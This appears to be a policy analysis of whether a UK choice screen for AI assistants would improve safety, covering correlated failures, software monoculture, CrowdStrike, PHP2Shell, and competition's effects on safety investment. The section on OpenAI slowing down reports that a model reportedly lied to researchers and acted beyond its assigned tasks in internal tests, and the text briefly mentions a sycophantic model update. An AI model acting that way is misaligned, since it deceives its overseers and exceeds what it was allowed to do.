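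**Var(*L*) = *p*(1 − *p*) [H + ρ(1 − H)]**

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance if everyone uses the same assistant. The bracket is the correlation between the failures of two randomly chosen users. With probability *H* they share an assistant and always fail together. With probability 1 − *H* they use different assistants, and their failures have correlation ρ.

If ρ is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the market shares are, so diversity doesn't lower the risk. If ρ is 0, the bracket equals H. Between these extremes, the bracket can't fall below ρ, however many assistants there are. The formula assumes that every assistant is equally reliable and that every pair has the same ρ. H is measured by model, not by brand.

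Bunching failures together matters only if a failure that hits twice as many people does more than twice as much harm. This is plausible for AI assistants. When a few people get dangerous medical advice, their friends and doctors can correct them, but that is harder if the friends and doctors got the same advice. If harm rises with the square of the share of users affected, one failure that hits everyone is as bad as 100 failures that each hit a tenth of users. If harm rises in proportion to that share, diversity has no benefit in this model. One argument for bunching is that people notice a large failure sooner and the developer is under more pressure to fix it.

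### A small shift and a large one

The following example uses four assistants with invented shares of 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent, and compares two shifts away from the first assistant. The smaller shift moves 1.3 percentage points to the second assistant, which is the effect Allcott and colleagues predicted for a search choice screen in Chrome. The larger moves 15 points, five to each of the other three assistants, which is close to what they predicted for a two-week trial followed by a choice.

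| | No change | 1.3-point shift | 15-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares (%) | 60, 20, 10, 10 | 58.7, 21.3, 10, 10 | 45, 25, 15, 15 |
| H | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Cut in variance if ρ = 0 | | 2.4% | 26% |
| Cut in variance if ρ = 0.5 | | 0.7% | 8% |
| Cut in variance if ρ = 0.8 | | 0.2% | 2.5% |

The small shift barely lowers the risk, even if failures are independent (ρ = 0). The large shift lowers it noticeably in that case, but most of the benefit disappears by ρ = 0.5. Published estimates of ρ for AI models range from about 0.65 for résumé ratings to 0.8 for forecasts, though both may be poor predictors of how correlated dangerous failures are.

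The 26 percent fall in variance makes the improvement look larger than it is, because variance is in squared units. The standard deviation, which is in the same units as the share of users, falls by only 14 percent.

More assistants would not solve the problem if ρ is high. If users spread out evenly over a huge number of separate models, H would fall almost to zero. This would cut the variance by about 30 percent at ρ = 0.5, but by less than 10 percent at ρ = 0.8. When ρ is high, making models fail differently would lower the risk more than moving users between them.

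### The chance that most users fail together

Variance can understate the benefit of diversity if the main danger is a failure that hits most people at once. Suppose *p* is 1 percent and failures are independent. With the starting shares, the leader has 60 percent of users and the other three assistants have 40 percent between them, so the chance that more than half of users are affected is the chance that the leader fails, which is 1 percent.

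Once the leader falls to 45 percent, its failure is no longer enough. At least one other assistant must fail on the same occasion, or all three of the others must fail while the leader works. The chance is:

0.01 × (1 − 0.99³) + 0.99 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 0.03 percent, or once in 3,400 occasions instead of once in 100. The 1.3-point shift leaves the chance at 1 percent, because one assistant still has 58.7 percent of users and its failure alone would affect most of them.

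Common failures remove most of this benefit. Suppose each assistant still fails 1 percent of the time, but half of its failures come from a cause that hits every model at once, such as a weakness in a training method that all developers use. The chance that over half of users are affected then falls only from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent, and no change in market shares could take it below 0.5 percent.

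The result also depends heavily on the threshold. In the independent case, the chance that at least a quarter of users are affected rises from about 1 percent to 2 percent after the large shift, because the second assistant now has a quarter of the market and can cause such a failure alone. Diversity replaces some very large failures with a greater number of fairly large ones. This is an improvement if harm grows steeply with the size of the failure, but nobody knows how large a failure must be to become a disaster, and the 50 percent threshold is arbitrary.

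### If the smaller assistants are less reliable

So far, every assistant has been equally reliable. Suppose instead that the leader fails 1 percent of the time and each of the others fails 2 percent of the time. The average share of users affected is then:

- 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 2% = 1.4% before the 15-point shift;
- 0.45 × 1% + 0.55 × 2% = 1.55% after it.

Average harm rises by about a tenth. But if failures are independent, the variance falls by 13 percent, half the earlier reduction, and the chance that over half of users are affected falls from 1 percent to 0.06 percent. Someone mainly worried about mass failures might accept the higher average harm.

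The trade looks much worse if the assistants share flaws. At ρ = 0.5, the average rises and so does the variance, by about 4 percent, because the extra failures at the smaller assistants outweigh the benefit of spreading users across assistants. These numbers are also invented, and a small market share doesn't make an assistant unreliable. But a regulator using a choice screen for safety would need to compare the assistants' failure rates as well as their market shares.

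### The argument over Windows

Security experts had a similar debate about Microsoft Windows more than 20 years ago. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that dependence on a single operating system endangered society. Windows then had at least 94 percent of the American consumer market. CCIA, the trade body that now doubts the case for a UK choice screen, published the paper.

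Spare computers protect a company well against random breakdowns, because the spare will probably be fine. But they offer little protection against a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, if they have the same flaw as the originals. In that case, only a different kind of computer helps. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50 percent of the computers in any critical industry or in government, and said that this would make the risk of monoculture moot.

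That claim is too strong. A 50 percent cap would stop a flaw in one system from reaching most computers, but two systems with half each still give an H of 0.5, and a flaw in either would reach half the machines. The analogy with worms is also imperfect. A worm spreads more slowly when many of the machines it tries to infect are immune, so diversity can protect some vulnerable machines too. A bad update to an AI assistant doesn't spread from user to user, so switching some people to Claude wouldn't protect those who stay with ChatGPT.

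Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later found three problems with its case for diversity, though he still considered monoculture dangerous (*The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, 2010). First, computers with the same operating system already differ in their settings, networks and antivirus software, so attacks rarely reach all of them. The Storm worm, for example, infected between 1 and 10 million computers out of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity costs money and requires expertise, and a single system secured by experts can be much safer than two set up by less expert staff. Third, two or three systems provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties in South America.

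The first criticism applies less to AI assistants. Users' different instructions and histories might protect some of them from a flaw, but the developer runs the model and can change it for everyone overnight. The third seems overstated if failures are independent, since going from one supplier to two equal ones halves the variance, but it is more accurate if the two share most of their flaws. Schneier adds that a network with several systems is open to attacks on any of them. This would matter to a company that gave three assistants access to the same files, but less to separate people who each use one.

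A supplier can also add variety within its own product. In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble some of its code to resist viruses and worms, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). A dominant AI developer could similarly divide its users between separately trained models, which would reduce H by model without anyone switching brands. However, the developer would have to pay for the extra training, and the models would probably share data and methods.

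### Programs that failed together

Engineers have long hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system runs the versions together and uses the majority answer. Airbus used a related method for the slats and flaps of its A310. Two programs ran at once, and the system disconnected if their results differed too much.

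*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to each write a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately and could not discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, different for every student, before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared their answers with those of a program they trusted.

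Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from California failed on all of them, so the California program would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia one.

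About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four students assumed they could compare two angles by comparing their cosines, which works in theory but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in either of two orders. The student with the most experience in this kind of programming shared several of the faults.

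Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not apply to other problems, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused these critics of making inaccurate statements.

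The experiment is more encouraging about diversity than its reputation suggests. The paper's counts imply an average ρ of about 0.02, because joint failures were rare compared with all failures. If 27 equal groups of people had each relied on a different program, no test case would have caused failures for more than 30 percent of people, whereas every failure would have affected everyone if they had all relied on the same program.

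The difference comes from how people use the programs. A voting system needs joint failures to be almost impossible, so even a small correlation invalidates the calculation. Spreading users across programs works well as long as most failures are separate. The correlation between AI models' failures may be much higher than 0.02, because the models learn from overlapping data, while the students shared only similar courses and textbooks.

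### Inputs that are hard for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already traced such joint failures to some inputs being harder than others, which can also make AI models' test errors overlap. Of all the programs people might write, let θ(*x*) be the proportion that would fail on input *x*. The average of θ over all inputs is *p*, the programs' average failure rate.

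Now choose two programs at random. The chance that both fail on a given input is θ(*x*)². Averaging this over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = *p*² + Var(θ)

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be *p*², where *p* is the average probability that one program fails. The actual probability exceeds *p*² by the variance in difficulty across inputs, so the programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

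Dividing Var(θ) by *p*(1 − *p*) gives the ρ in the variance formula. Even a small ρ can make a voting system much less reliable. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a typical program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of programs to fail, which implies a ρ of about 0.03. Five programs with a majority vote are then about 100 times as reliable as one program, but they would be more than 100,000 times as reliable if they failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, instead of the five that would be enough if failures were independent. If some inputs cause more than half of all programs to fail, adding programs can make the system less reliable.

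Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation number could describe how programs fail together, and the example with four assistants supports them. When half of all failures were common to every model, ρ was about 0.5, and the 15-point shift roughly halved the chance that most users would be affected. If failures instead happened only on the hardest 2 percent of occasions, and each model had about a 50 percent chance of failing on those, each assistant would still fail 1 percent of the time and ρ would still be about 0.5. But the chance that most users would be affected would be about 1 percent both before and after the shift.

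The variance falls by 8 percent in both cases, so a regulator can't use it to tell them apart. To know whether moving users would prevent mass failures, the regulator would need data on how many models fail on the same occasion, and how often. The published correlations for AI models don't include this.

Later work on the theory suggests that it matters how suppliers differ. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended the model to programs written with deliberately different methods and found that this makes simultaneous failures less likely. By the same reasoning, an assistant whose developer uses unusual data or training methods would add more protection than one whose developer follows the industry's standard approach. A choice screen that lists providers by popularity does not favour such a developer.

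Testing can reduce diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. If every AI developer fixed the failures revealed by the same safety test, each assistant would be safer, but the remaining flaws would be those the test had missed in all of them. Fixing the failures is still usually worthwhile, because removing a failure from every assistant is better than leaving it in only some.

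The main obstacle to N-version programming used to be the cost of writing several versions of a program. AI has made code so cheap that people are experimenting with the method again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This doesn't make diversity among assistants much more affordable, because training five leading AI models costs much more than having one model write five programs.

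### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent updates about new threats. This update made the software check 21 pieces of information when it had only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The software tried to read the missing 21st value, and Windows crashed. Earlier tests had missed the mistake because they accepted anything in the 21st position.

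CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the update was live for only 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. But withdrawing it didn't repair computers that had already crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows devices.

The damage was far out of proportion to that percentage. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), an insurer's analysis, estimated that the outage disrupted about a quarter of the 500 largest American companies and cost them $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. The companies affected included all six airlines on the list and about three-quarters of the health companies and banks.

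CrowdStrike had only about 15 percent of its market in 2023 but worked with 298 of the Fortune 500, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The Cloud Security Alliance's *What We Can Learn from the 2024 CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) gives a share of 18 percent. Either share would have added only 0.02 or 0.03 to H. A regulator looking at the whole market would have seen little danger, because CrowdStrike's customers were concentrated among large companies that provide essential services.

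Most of the country's hospitals might use the same AI assistant even if only 10 percent of consumers use it. The 50 percent limit that Geer and colleagues proposed would have addressed this risk better, since it applied to each critical industry separately.

The outage is also evidence that diversity limits damage. Linux and Mac computers did not crash. Only 21 percent of the software and IT companies in the Fortune 500 had outages, and Axios attributes this to most software companies running on Linux. If those companies had used Windows, the failure could have spread to the many businesses that depend on them.

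After the outage, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said it revealed how concentration can make systems fragile. An article in ProMarket replied that "concentration protects against attacks every day". CrowdStrike says it uses data from customers' computers to improve protection against the latest threats, which supports this to some extent, because a company with more customers sees more attacks. An outage is also much more visible than the attacks a security company prevents, so a single outage can't show whether concentration is harmful overall.

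CrowdStrike's main remedy was to release updates of this kind in stages, starting with a small group of computers and moving to larger groups only if nothing went wrong, which did not involve more suppliers. It also gave customers more control over when they receive these updates. Before the outage, customers could keep some computers on an older version of the software itself, but that setting didn't cover the kind of update that failed.

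Staged release could reduce the danger from a bad update to an AI assistant far more than a choice screen would. If a developer gives a new model to 1 percent of its users and finds a fault before releasing it more widely, the fault affects at most 1 percent of them, whatever the company's market share. This works best when the fault is obvious, like a computer crash. The developer might not learn from a small group of users that a model has started to encourage delusions, especially if those users like its answers. Staging also wouldn't help with a flaw that every version of the model already has.

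### The PHP flaws

In October 2026 security researchers revealed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the flaws, together called PHP2Shell, had existed for more than a decade. Researchers found them in 2024, but they remained unfixed because nobody knew how to exploit them. In 2026 a team at the company Calif used AI to help build working attacks and reported them to the foundation that maintains PHP.

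An attacker could use the flaws to run code on a website's server without logging in. The PHP team released fixes for four versions of the language on 21 October (Tsai, 2026, *PHP2Shell*), and some websites went offline until they could install them. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts came on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and that mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out. Many servers were also running outdated versions of PHP.

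Whittaker says that the world largely averted a wave of mass hacks, and SC Media UK ran the headline *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The harm was limited even though this looks like an ideal case for the monoculture argument, because one shared component exposed more than half of the web, and different owners and designs didn't protect sites that used the same code underneath. There was still some real harm. In one attack, suspected China-linked hackers took control of 25 servers and targeted a US government environment, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the industry had overreacted.

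It's hard to tell how much the emergency response prevented. If website owners stopped the attacks by updating quickly or going offline, the alarm was justified even though little happened. The monoculture may even have helped, since one team's discovery alerted all the owners and one set of fixes protected sites everywhere. With ten competing languages, a flaw in any one would have exposed fewer sites, but researchers would have had ten sets of code to check.

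The number of people exposed to a flaw is therefore a poor estimate of the number it will harm. The CrowdStrike update crashed machines as soon as they processed it, while the PHP flaws did nothing until someone attacked a particular server. A bad update to an AI assistant resembles the CrowdStrike failure because it reaches people without an attacker. A hidden weakness that lets someone manipulate the assistant resembles the PHP flaws, and the developer may have time to fix it before most users are harmed. The variance formula treats both as happening all at once, so it fits bad updates better and probably overstates the danger from hidden weaknesses that developers can fix quickly.

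## Whether more competition would weaken safety investment

Competition can push AI developers to cut corners on safety, but it also lets users leave a company that does. Studies of software security have found effects in both directions. A choice screen would probably have little effect on safety investment, because it would move users between existing assistants, while developers compete mostly to build the most capable model.

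### How competition could reduce safety

A company with little competition can charge well above its costs and spend some of the difference on safety. Rivals force prices down, which leaves less money for work that customers rarely notice.

Competition also pressures developers not to delay releases, because customers can switch to a better assistant while a developer spends an extra month testing its model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes how fast OpenAI was moving in September 2026. The company launched GPT-6 Astra early that month, followed it with GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and was planning another Astra model for October.

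Fixed costs are another problem, because much safety work costs the same however many people use the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring models during training and testing adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run them at those stages. A developer with a tenth as many users would pay ten times as much per user to monitor a training run of the same size.

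These arguments show that competition can make safety harder to afford, but a company with less competition might spend its extra money on more chips or payments to shareholders instead of safety.

### A race with a single winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of the worry about speed, in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

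- Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works.

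The letter *e* stands for enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

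*s* = μ/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. When μ and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 in a race between two teams and 0.2 in a race between five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. A team in a crowded race is less likely to win, so it gives less weight to the danger of its own AI.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. The table shows results from their formulas at a moderate level of enmity, 0.5.

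| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be a weak team when there are five teams than when there are fewer.

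AI companies today are probably closest to the bottom row, since they can test each other's released models, though they know less about unreleased ones. In that row, the leader can be careful only when it is far ahead of the second team.

The model makes extreme assumptions. It has one race with one winner, precautions only slow a team down, and nobody can buy a safer product or punish a reckless company. Real developers release new AI models every few months and have to sell them. The conclusion about the number of teams also concerns only those capable of building the first powerful AI, not companies that put their own brand on another company's AI model.

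### When customers can leave

Customers' ability to switch assistants weakens the case against competition. If people find out that an assistant gives dangerous advice, they can move to a competitor's, and the developer they leave loses money. A monopolist doesn't face this threat.

Arrah-Marie Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, modelled this for free products such as web browsers. Companies choose how much to spend on security, and users who aren't loyal to a product divide themselves in proportion to how secure each one is. In equilibrium each company's level of security is:

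√[(1 − *B*) × (*n* − 1)/*n*² × *a*/φ]

Here *n* is the number of companies, *B* is the proportion of users who stay with their product whatever happens, *a* is the revenue from each user, and φ reflects the cost of security.

A monopolist spends nothing on security in this model, because its users have no alternative and a safer product would attract no new ones. Security is highest with two companies. It is about 6 percent lower with three and 20 percent lower with five, because each company is competing for a smaller part of the market. User loyalty also reduces security, since a company doesn't have to compete for loyal users.

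There are already well over two assistants. The assumption that no new users can join also fits browsers better than assistants. Total use of assistants is still growing, so even a monopolist would have some reason to make its assistant safe enough to attract new users.

How a company makes its money can also affect how much it invests in security. In *A Model of Information Security and Competition*, de Cornière and Taylor (2024) studied two rival companies whose users differ in how much they know about security. Hackers prefer large targets, so a badly protected company becomes less attractive to users as it grows. Better security removes this drawback, so companies that charge for their products compete harder on price to win more users. To avoid that price competition, both companies spend less on security than would be best for society, and sometimes less than a monopolist would.

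If advertising funds a product, companies can't compete by cutting its price, but they can use better security to win users from each other. De Cornière and Taylor find that such companies may even spend too much on security when enough users are knowledgeable. AI assistants earn money from both subscriptions and free users, so they fall somewhere between products funded by advertising and products that users pay for. The reasoning also applies better to attacks on an assistant than to accidents, because having more users doesn't make a company more likely to release a bad update.

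Both models depend on users noticing how safe a product is. Kolfal, Patterson and Yeo, in *Market Impact on IT Security Spending*, likewise found that the best level of security spending for two competing companies depends heavily on how customers respond to incidents. This weakens the case for competition in AI. People notice when an assistant deletes their files, but many liked the flattery of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and competition for satisfied users can make flaws like that worse.

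### What happened with security patches

The closest real-world evidence is about how quickly software companies release patches, the updates that fix security flaws. Fast patches protect users but cost the company money, so patch speed is a reasonable measure of a company's effort on security.

*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) compared flaws that affected several companies' products. When companies selling similar products had the same flaw, customers could see who was slow to fix it. This competition led companies to release patches 52 days earlier on average. Separately, the fear that another company would patch first sped up releases by about 24 days, because a patch reveals to attackers where the flaw is.

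The same study offers some support for the argument about fixed costs. Companies that sold more of a product patched it faster: 10 percent more sales was associated with a patch about 2.5 days earlier. But that difference is small compared with the 52 days from having a competitor.

In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), the four researchers again compared flaws shared by different numbers of companies. They found that patches came sooner when more companies shared a flaw, whether the other companies were direct rivals or sold to different markets.

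Jo reached the opposite conclusion about browsers. She measured how long browser makers took to patch 586 security flaws that outside researchers reported to them between 2007 and 2016. The average was 100 days. She controlled for the severity and type of each flaw, the age of the software, the company, the date, and whether the flaw became public on schedule.

Companies released patches about five days sooner when there was one fewer competitor (95 percent confidence interval: roughly one to ten days). The number of browsers with a meaningful market share varied only between four and eight, so the study provides little evidence about monopoly. About three-quarters of the flaws were in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, so the result largely reflects how one company behaved as its market changed. Jo's later article, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (2024), used data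 from 2009 to 2018 and found an effect in the same direction.

In one version of Jo's analysis, losing a competitor cut the time to patch by about 7 percent for ordinary browser makers but increased it by about 21 percent for one with at least 40 percent of the market. The difference is statistically significant in that version but not in a simpler regression. The result for dominant companies is the most relevant to ChatGPT, which has more than 40 percent of use on every measure, and it suggests that a market leader patches faster when it has more rivals.

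de Cornière and Taylor call the evidence on competition and patching mixed, which is fair, but the two sets of results are less contradictory than they seem. Arora and his colleagues asked what happens when rivals have to fix the same flaw, and Jo asked what happens when there are more rivals in the market. A company might hurry to avoid finishing last and still spend less overall when it has more competitors.

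The results from shared flaws would apply most directly to a jailbreak that works on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because users and journalists could compare how fast each developer fixed it. They are less useful for predicting what happens before a launch, when the pressure to race is strongest, because careful testing often delays a new model, whereas a patch doesn't.

### What AI developers have promised

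Two leading developers have safety policies that take their competitors' actions into account. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep the more protective safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

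Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment to pause development from its safety policy. It had previously promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

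Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

The policy now contains three promises that depend on competitors:

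- If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay anything.

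The first of these is close to the race model, in which a leader with a big enough lead can act safely without losing the race. The other two could make competition help safety, because one company's improvement would put pressure on another. But the promises don't cover the most dangerous case, a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the promises don't cover, which is weaker than its old commitment.

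The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Whether or not that is fair, the revised policy is the clearest evidence that competition has weakened a safety policy, since Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason for the change. But it doesn't show that Anthropic spent less on safety afterwards.

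### When OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI's decision to slow development of its Astra model is evidence on the other side. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model and would slow the work until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risks.

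OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It was also responding to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so these measures weren't purely precautionary. The delay was fairly short, with GPT-6 Astra coming out in September.

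According to Ray (2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*), OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. In internal tests, the model had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers, and acted beyond the tasks they gave it. Gangwar notes that OpenAI had expected a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help.

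OpenAI therefore gave up a potentially valuable product while Google and Anthropic were competing hard with it. This is a good counterexample to the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, but it doesn't show that competition has no effect. A model that lies and goes beyond its instructions is also a bad product, particularly for businesses that want it to work unsupervised, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to give it up. It also had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime, and it released another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test would be whether a company would give up a model that customers loved and only its safety team worried about.

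### Requests for a common speed limit

Many people who work at AI companies think individual restraint isn't enough. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

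In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. OpenAI has separately said it will work with other developers on voluntary standards and favours international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

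A shared waiting period would address the race directly, because no company would lose ground by waiting. Established companies might also want one for other reasons. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Mandatory assessments would add a fixed cost that is hardest on small developers. But the letter came from employees, who have less to gain from keeping out competitors, and its signatories also worry about regulatory capture.

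### How much a choice screen would change

A choice screen redistributes users among existing assistants. In the race model, this changes neither the number of teams nor the capability gap between the top two. The promises in the safety policies would not change either, because they don't depend on how many people use a rival's app. OpenAI's clause depends on whether a rival releases a dangerous system, and Anthropic's promises depend on who can build a highly capable model and how well they protect it.

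A small shift would also involve a modest amount of money. Suppose 40 million people in the UK use AI assistants and a third of them pay $20 a month. In Zou's American survey, about a third of ChatGPT's users had a paid plan.

| | One-point shift | 15-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| Users who move | 400,000 | 6 million |
| Revenue that moves, per year | $32 million | $480 million |
| Users who move, as a share of ChatGPT's 1.1 billion monthly users | 0.04% | 0.5% |

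These revenue figures are probably too high, because some survey respondents had plans from an employer or school, and someone who taps an unfamiliar name while setting up a phone is less likely to pay for it. Even at the full estimate of $32 million, the one-point shift is worth much less than the $200 million contract that OpenAI signed with the US Department of Defense, and it probably would not change how long a developer tests a model. The 15-point shift is large enough for a company to care about, especially if other countries copied the UK.

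A choice screen wouldn't affect what business customers buy, and they care a lot about which model can do the most work unsupervised. Investors have similar reasons to reward the most capable model. A developer that fell behind on capability could lose customers everywhere, regardless of its position on a British choice screen.

Fixed safety costs per user would change more noticeably, rising for developers that lost users and falling for those that gained them. If ChatGPT lost one percentage point of the worldwide market to Claude, its costs per user would rise by about 2 percent, and Claude's would fall by about 8 percent. With a 15-point shift, ChatGPT's would rise by 36 percent and Claude's would fall by 56 percent. The average across all users wouldn't change, because the same developers would still serve the same number of people.

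A choice screen could have a small benefit by making users less loyal. Suppose that 80 percent of users would never leave their assistant. In Jo's model, reducing that share to 79 percent would raise each company's security by about 2.5 percent, and reducing it to 65 percent would raise security by about 32 percent. These estimates assume that the newly willing users can tell which assistants are safe. They also assume that these users stay willing to switch, though a screen they see once may make them consider switching only once.

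The calculation would change if a choice screen led to a new frontier developer. Most new entrants would probably license another company's model, but a very effective screen might bring a smaller developer such as Mistral enough users and investment to compete with the leaders. That would give people another independently built model, but it would also add another developer to the race to build frontier models.

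## Whether more assistants would be harder to keep safe

Even if every developer spent the same on safety, more assistants would mean more models to test and more companies that would each have to fix any shared flaw. A choice screen would add little to this work, because the assistants on it already exist and anyone can download them. The bigger risk is that the screen would send people to assistants with weaker protections, and the UK's draft rules would do little to prevent that.

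### Testing and supervision

As an invented example, suppose a thorough outside test of a new model takes 20 person-days and each developer releases six major models a year. Testing one developer's models would take 120 person-days a year, and testing ten developers' models would take 1,200. The work grows with the number of separately built models because testing one can't rule out a flaw in another.

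A regulator with too few staff could start with the most popular assistants. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had 93 percent of visits to the main assistants' websites in October 2026, so testing three developers' models would cover most use. If people were spread evenly over ten developers, testing three of them would cover only 30 percent. A choice screen that moved one or two percent of users would barely change the regulator's job.

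Licensing also reduces the work of testing. Ten brands that run on three models need only three sets of model tests, plus a check of each brand's own instructions and filters. A monoculture therefore takes less work to inspect because many assistants share a model, which is also why it is dangerous.

Each new provider also needs supervision. On 24 November 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent that carries out tasks for its user, in the UK, and the CMA (2026) expects similar products in the coming months. The CMA, which enforces consumer law, prepared for the launch with the regulators for data protection, financial services and communications. It says consumer law already applies to such agents. New entrants therefore don't need new rules, but up to four regulators may question each one.

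### After someone finds a flaw

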